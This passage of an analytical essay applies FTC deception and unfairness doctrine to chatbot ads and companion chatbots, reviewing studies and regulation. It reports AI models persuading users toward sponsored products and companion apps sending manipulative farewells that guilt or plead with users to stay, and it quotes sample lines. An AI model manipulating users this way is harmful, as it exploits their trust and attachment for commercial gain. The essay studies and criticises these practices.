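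The result for the "Sponsored" label matters most for Atleson's rule. With the label and a warning at the start, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.47). The standard errors imply a rough 95% range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the label may have had no effect, or it may have removed about a third of the increase that persuasion had produced. The unlabelled version also ran in January and the labelled one in February, with different recruits. The study does show fairly clearly that a majority of people can see a label and still follow the advice.

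The low detection score in the labelled group is also hard to interpret. The researchers asked about bias, and someone who saw the labels may not have considered an openly sponsored book to be biased treatment.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. The 5-point drop is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. Salvi and colleagues call these effects modest, but the test probably understates how many people would have chosen differently had they known, because nobody got the chance to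 pick a different book.

These findings apply only indirectly to ChatGPT's ads. The researchers told the models to persuade, while OpenAI says its ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Ordinary ChatGPT ads are closer to the two placement conditions, but those conditions mixed unlabelled sponsored books into the results, whereas ChatGPT puts a labelled card below the answer. Sponsored Agents could be closer to the labelled persuasion condition. A user who clicks an ad knows that a business is involved, but that knowledge may not protect her much if the business instructs its agent to sell.

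A company might use the result as a legal defence, arguing that if a label barely changes what people choose, leaving it out is not material and so not deceptive. I doubt this argument would succeed, because the FTC's 2015 statement treats a false impression of independence as likely to matter to consumers, and some participants did change their minds once they knew.

The eBook study provides less evidence of unfairness, which requires substantial injury. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and participants spent none of their own money. Tests on flights come closer to showing a real loss. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when an operator gently nudged them to. It also reports that users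 can defend themselves with a short prompt asking for a table, which cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, users have to suspect something before they think to ask for a table.

### Paid influence with no ad to label

Qiu and Mei consider what happens when payment changes the answer itself rather than filling a slot beside it. Theirs is a conceptual paper without an experiment of its own. They define commercial influence as the difference that a paid intervention makes to the chance that the system recommends a product:

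P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences, c is the conversation, π is the intervention, and ∅ means no intervention. "Do" means that someone deliberately makes the change, as in an experiment. If a chatbot would name a certain lender in 10 of 100 conversations about roof repairs, and a deal raises that to 30, the influence is 20 percentage points.

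Naming a product is only the most visible way to produce such a difference. A treadmill maker that dominates its market could pay for fitness answers that recommend buying a treadmill without naming its brand. A travel assistant could send every search to one booking site, so the user never sees what other sites offer. A chatbot could also repeatedly praise certain trade-offs over months, until users regard the preference as their own. Qiu and Mei admit that direct evidence of companies shaping preferences this way is limited.

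They argue that this kind of influence leaves no particular words to mark as "Sponsored". This is true of single phrases, but a company could still put a notice on the whole answer saying that a treadmill maker pays for its fitness advice. Markey raised a harder case, in which a deal changes the training data. The effects could be spread thinly over millions of answers, and even the company might not know which ones to label. To apply the formula, an auditor would need a version of the model without the deal for comparison, which only the developer could supply. For influence through training, an enforceable ban on such deals looks more practical than disclosure.

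### Utah's binding rule

Utah has turned part of Atleson's advice into law. H.B. 452, which took effect in May 2025, covers mental-health chatbots, meaning those that hold conversations like a therapist's and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. Such a chatbot may advertise a product in a conversation only if it clearly identifies the ad as an ad and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. The duty to disclose agreements comes close to what Atleson asked for, but unlike his post, the law binds companies, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

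Utah also restricts using what a person types to choose which ads they see. OpenAI's method of matching ads to the topic of the chat would therefore face legal problems in a therapy app. The law generally does not cover general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, even though many people tell ChatGPT the same things they would tell a therapist.

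## Companion chatbots that play on attachment

A company can profit from people's trust in a chatbot without showing ads. Companies offer companion chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support, and make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes ads. These all tend to bring in more when users stay longer. How well Atleson's first warning fits these products depends partly on his claim that people give unearned trust to products that seem human.

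### Whether a humanlike manner raises trust

The largest recent test only partly supports him. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat briefly with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some used a version with a human name, emojis and informal language. Others used one that was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions, and the rest got both treatments or neither.

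People who got both rated the chatbot about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people who got neither, and they sent it more messages. But they did not trust it more. In a game with real rewards, both groups entrusted the chatbot with almost the same number of points. They also rated its competence about equally, which may explain the result. Trust varied somewhat by country, with Brazilians reporting more trust in the humanlike versions and Japanese participants less trust in one of them, but those groups had only about 100 people each. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots.

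Smaller studies have found similar results. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied the warmth and competence of a chatbot for 58 people, most of them young. Trust was 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale for the warmest chatbot than for the least warm, and 2.3 points higher for the most competent than for the least competent. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 students in Singapore to talk to ChatGPT as a friend for five days. Compared with five days of keeping a journal, the chats made AI seem more empathetic and more alive, but no more trustworthy.

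Atleson mentioned chatbots that say "I". *Humanizing Machines*, a 2025 review, cites studies in which first-person pronouns and emotional language made answers seem more credible. The same cues made people angrier when the chatbot let them down.

One experiment comes closer to what Atleson meant by "unearned". In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave six factual questions to 199 people, who could check anything online and use a chatbot that answered half the questions wrongly. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Both versions were wrong equally often, so the extra agreement was unearned.

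Atleson's claim is therefore too broad. Humanlike design fairly reliably makes people treat a chatbot as company, and in the largest study it made them talk more, but it raises trust only sometimes, and usually by less than competence does. This should reassure people worried about chatbots that give financial advice more than people worried about companion chatbots, because a companion app can make money just from users talking to it.

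### The sequel of June 2024

Atleson's sequel, *Succor Borne Every Minute*, came out on 11 June 2024 and dealt with bots marketed for companionship, romance, therapy or contact with dead relatives. The title puns on the saying that there's a sucker born every minute. It gave companies five prohibitions:

- Don't misrepresent what the service is or can do. ("Your AI girlfriends are neither girls nor friends.")
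- Don't offer it without adequately reducing the risk of harmful output.
- Don't put ads in the chat without making clear that they are paid content.
- Don't use people's relationships with bots for commercial manipulation.
- Don't violate users' privacy.

The fourth of the five "don'ts" added the most to the 2023 post. Atleson wrote that a company shouldn't use attachment to get people to pay for more services or to steer them to affiliated businesses. He applied the same idea to cancellation, writing that a bot should not plead "not to be turned off", as HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*, the lawyers Culp, Harned and Rovai took this to cover pleas meant to keep people paying for a subscription.

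Attachment works differently from the trust described in the FTC's 2023 post. The homeowner took the roof loan because she thought the chatbot had given her good advice. Someone attached to a companion chatbot may know that a subscription is poor value and pay anyway, because she doesn't want to lose the companion or hurt it. If she has no false belief, deception law gives her little help, and the FTC would have to rely on unfairness.

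### Farewells that keep people talking

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that many companion apps sent pleading messages to users who wanted to end a chat. They first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the window, by searching old conversations for 60 phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A goodbye appeared in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of chats in two newer datasets. The share was over half in some of the longest conversations, although a stray "goodbye" is also more likely to appear in a longer chat.

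The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said it was leaving. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, suggesting that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and acting as if the user needed permission to go.

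PolyBuzz's companions replied manipulatively 59% of the time and Talkie's 57%, against 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast, produced no such replies. The headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; including it would lower the figure to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But it differs from the others in several ways, including its focus on mental health and its lack of paid extras, so it's unclear which difference matters.

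The audit also doesn't show that anyone at these companies wanted clingy replies. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character may be clingy because a user wrote it to be possessive. Atleson's 2023 post covered unintended steering too, so lack of intent would be a weak excuse, but it affects what the company has to fix.

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults to test whether the replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a preset goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another experiment had 1,137 people read a single exchange of this kind and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using the app.

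| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
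| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The researchers' claim that such lines raise engagement "up to 14×" is based on how many messages people sent after the teasing "one more thing". The multiple is so large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell wrote almost nothing. People who got the tease stayed an extra 82 seconds.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity helped explain why the tease worked. In the third experiment, with 1,160 people, the tease worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five lines, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote back briefly to object. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Among 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% were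 polite about it, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. People reported their emotions only afterwards, so the evidence about why they stayed is weaker than the evidence that they stayed.

Some of these lines are riskier for a company than others. Pleading and grabbing made people more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and say that the company deserved a lawsuit. The tease held people longest and had no significant effect on any of these, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. Companies responding to customer complaints might therefore drop the crude pleas and keep the tease. These were only stated intentions about a fictional app, though, and real users might cancel more or less often.

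The experiments provide little evidence about devoted users. Participants had just met Jessie, and the software told them when to say goodbye, so they had no reason of their own to leave. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might ignore a tease but find a plea very hard to resist. The researchers also measured time and messages, not whether such farewells harmed people's finances, sleep or health.

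### Whether such a farewell is unfair

Suppose an adult says goodnight and her companion chatbot replies that it exists solely for her and needs her to stay. As with the roof loan, an unfairness case would depend on whether the practice injured consumers, whether they could reasonably have avoided the injury, and whether the benefits outweighed it.

In the experiment, this plea kept people for an average of 26 extra seconds. The FTC could again add up small losses, since a million users losing 26 seconds each would lose more than 7,000 hours a night. It could also argue that a lonely person who hears the plea every night may lose much more. The company would reply that its customers choose to spend whole evenings chatting, so a slightly longer chat is hardly an injury. It could also cite the FTC's 1980 policy statement, under which emotional effects do not ordinarily make a practice unfair.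 The company has the better argument unless the FTC can show lost money or damage to health.

The company would also say that she could close the app, as most participants did within a minute or two. The FTC's best answer is that the plea exploits the manners and affection that make closing it difficult. Some evidence suggests that losing a companion can hurt. Replika users described something like grief when Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play feature. However, saying goodnight is not a final loss, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed posts on five Reddit forums, found that people's reactions depend partly on how final the loss seems.

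De Freitas found in earlier work that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, while the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) calls the evidence of benefits mixed. The FTC would not need to settle that dispute, because it would be challenging only the plea, and Flourish offers companionship without one. Even so, a case about one plea to one adult would probably not meet the injury requirement.

The harm would be easier to measure if the companion said it would be lonely unless the user bought the $10 monthly plan. If 50,000 people paid for a year, they would spend $6 million, and the FTC would no longer have to put a value on lost seconds. The company would still argue that the price was on the screen and that the user got the features she paid for. The FTC would want evidence that the plea caused purchases, such as an internal test comparing sales with and without it. Its case would be stronger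 if the user were trying to cancel. One plea above a working "cancel" button is mostly irritating, but repeated pleas with no button would resemble the obstacles to cancellation that the FTC alleged at Vonage.

A child has less chance of avoiding the harm. A ten-year-old may believe that the companion really will be lonely, and parents who could limit her use may never see the chat. Deception is also easier to argue, because the FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of the group it targets. Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that the character is not a real person and that users should treat its words as fiction. That might be a good defence against an adult's complaint, but a weaker one when the user is ten. To prove unfairness, the FTC would still have to show the injury, and De Freitas and colleagues did not test children.

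### The FTC's orders of September 2025

The FTC has asked for some of the missing evidence. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion products. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

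The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks how each company makes money from companions and whether it has linked that revenue to measures of use. Companies must describe any feature that makes chats longer or more frequent, intentionally or not. They must also report monthly revenue by age group and how many minutes people spend in a chat, including figures for the heaviest users. Full answers could show whether a company knew that clingy farewells kept people talking, and perhaps what it earned from them. The order also asks what companies tell users about paid recommendations and how many employees work on AI ethics, staff whom Atleson had advised companies not to fire.

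In public, the FTC emphasised other dangers. Its press release focused on children and teenagers, and Commissioner Mark Meador wrote about self-harm and sexual conversations with minors. The choice of companies also limits what the study can show about farewells. Of the five apps that gave manipulative replies in the audit, the study covers only the company behind Character.ai, and not those behind PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates.

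The FTC has not yet published its findings. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that companies were cooperating and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year", which would be quick for a type of study that usually takes about five years. He said he did not want to "learn about the market through enforcement". He plans to enforce existing law on deception and unfairness, but he talked mainly about checking whether companies' claims are false, which could miss a farewell that makes no factual claim. The separate investigation that the FTC confirmed in September 2026 seems unlikely to address such farewells, since CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the investigation's October demands to safety incidents.

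### Complaints, state laws and lawsuits

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika, for deceptive marketing and product design. Their complaint was close to Atleson's theory, since it alleged commercial manipulation as well as harm. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka promised vulnerable people therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence. Encode, another of the groups, described Replika as "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". The FTC appears not to have announced any action in response.

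States have moved faster, though often to address other dangers. By June 2026, according to MLex, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted limits on companion chatbots to stop them from encouraging self-harm or producing sexual content. At least seven had specific rules on how chatbots interact with minors.

California's SB 243 also addresses engagement by requiring companion apps to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator. The reminder may help with very long sessions, but by itself it does nothing about farewells. An app could tell a child to take a break and, when she says goodbye a few minutes later, have her companion beg her to stay.

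The best-known lawsuits mostly concern suicides and delusions rather than manipulative sales. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, and Mills reports settlements in five such cases involving companion platforms. A family that sues over a suicide, or over delusions that a chatbot encouraged, has to connect the product to that harm, but it could win even if the company never tried to sell the user anything. Atleson's sequel would cover a company that used a lonely man's attachment to sell him an upgrade, even if a bad purchase was the only harm he suffered. The two kinds of case could overlap if a company prolonged a vulnerable person's chats to raise revenue. Internal records linking chat time to revenue, like those the FTC has requested, would then be useful evidence in both.
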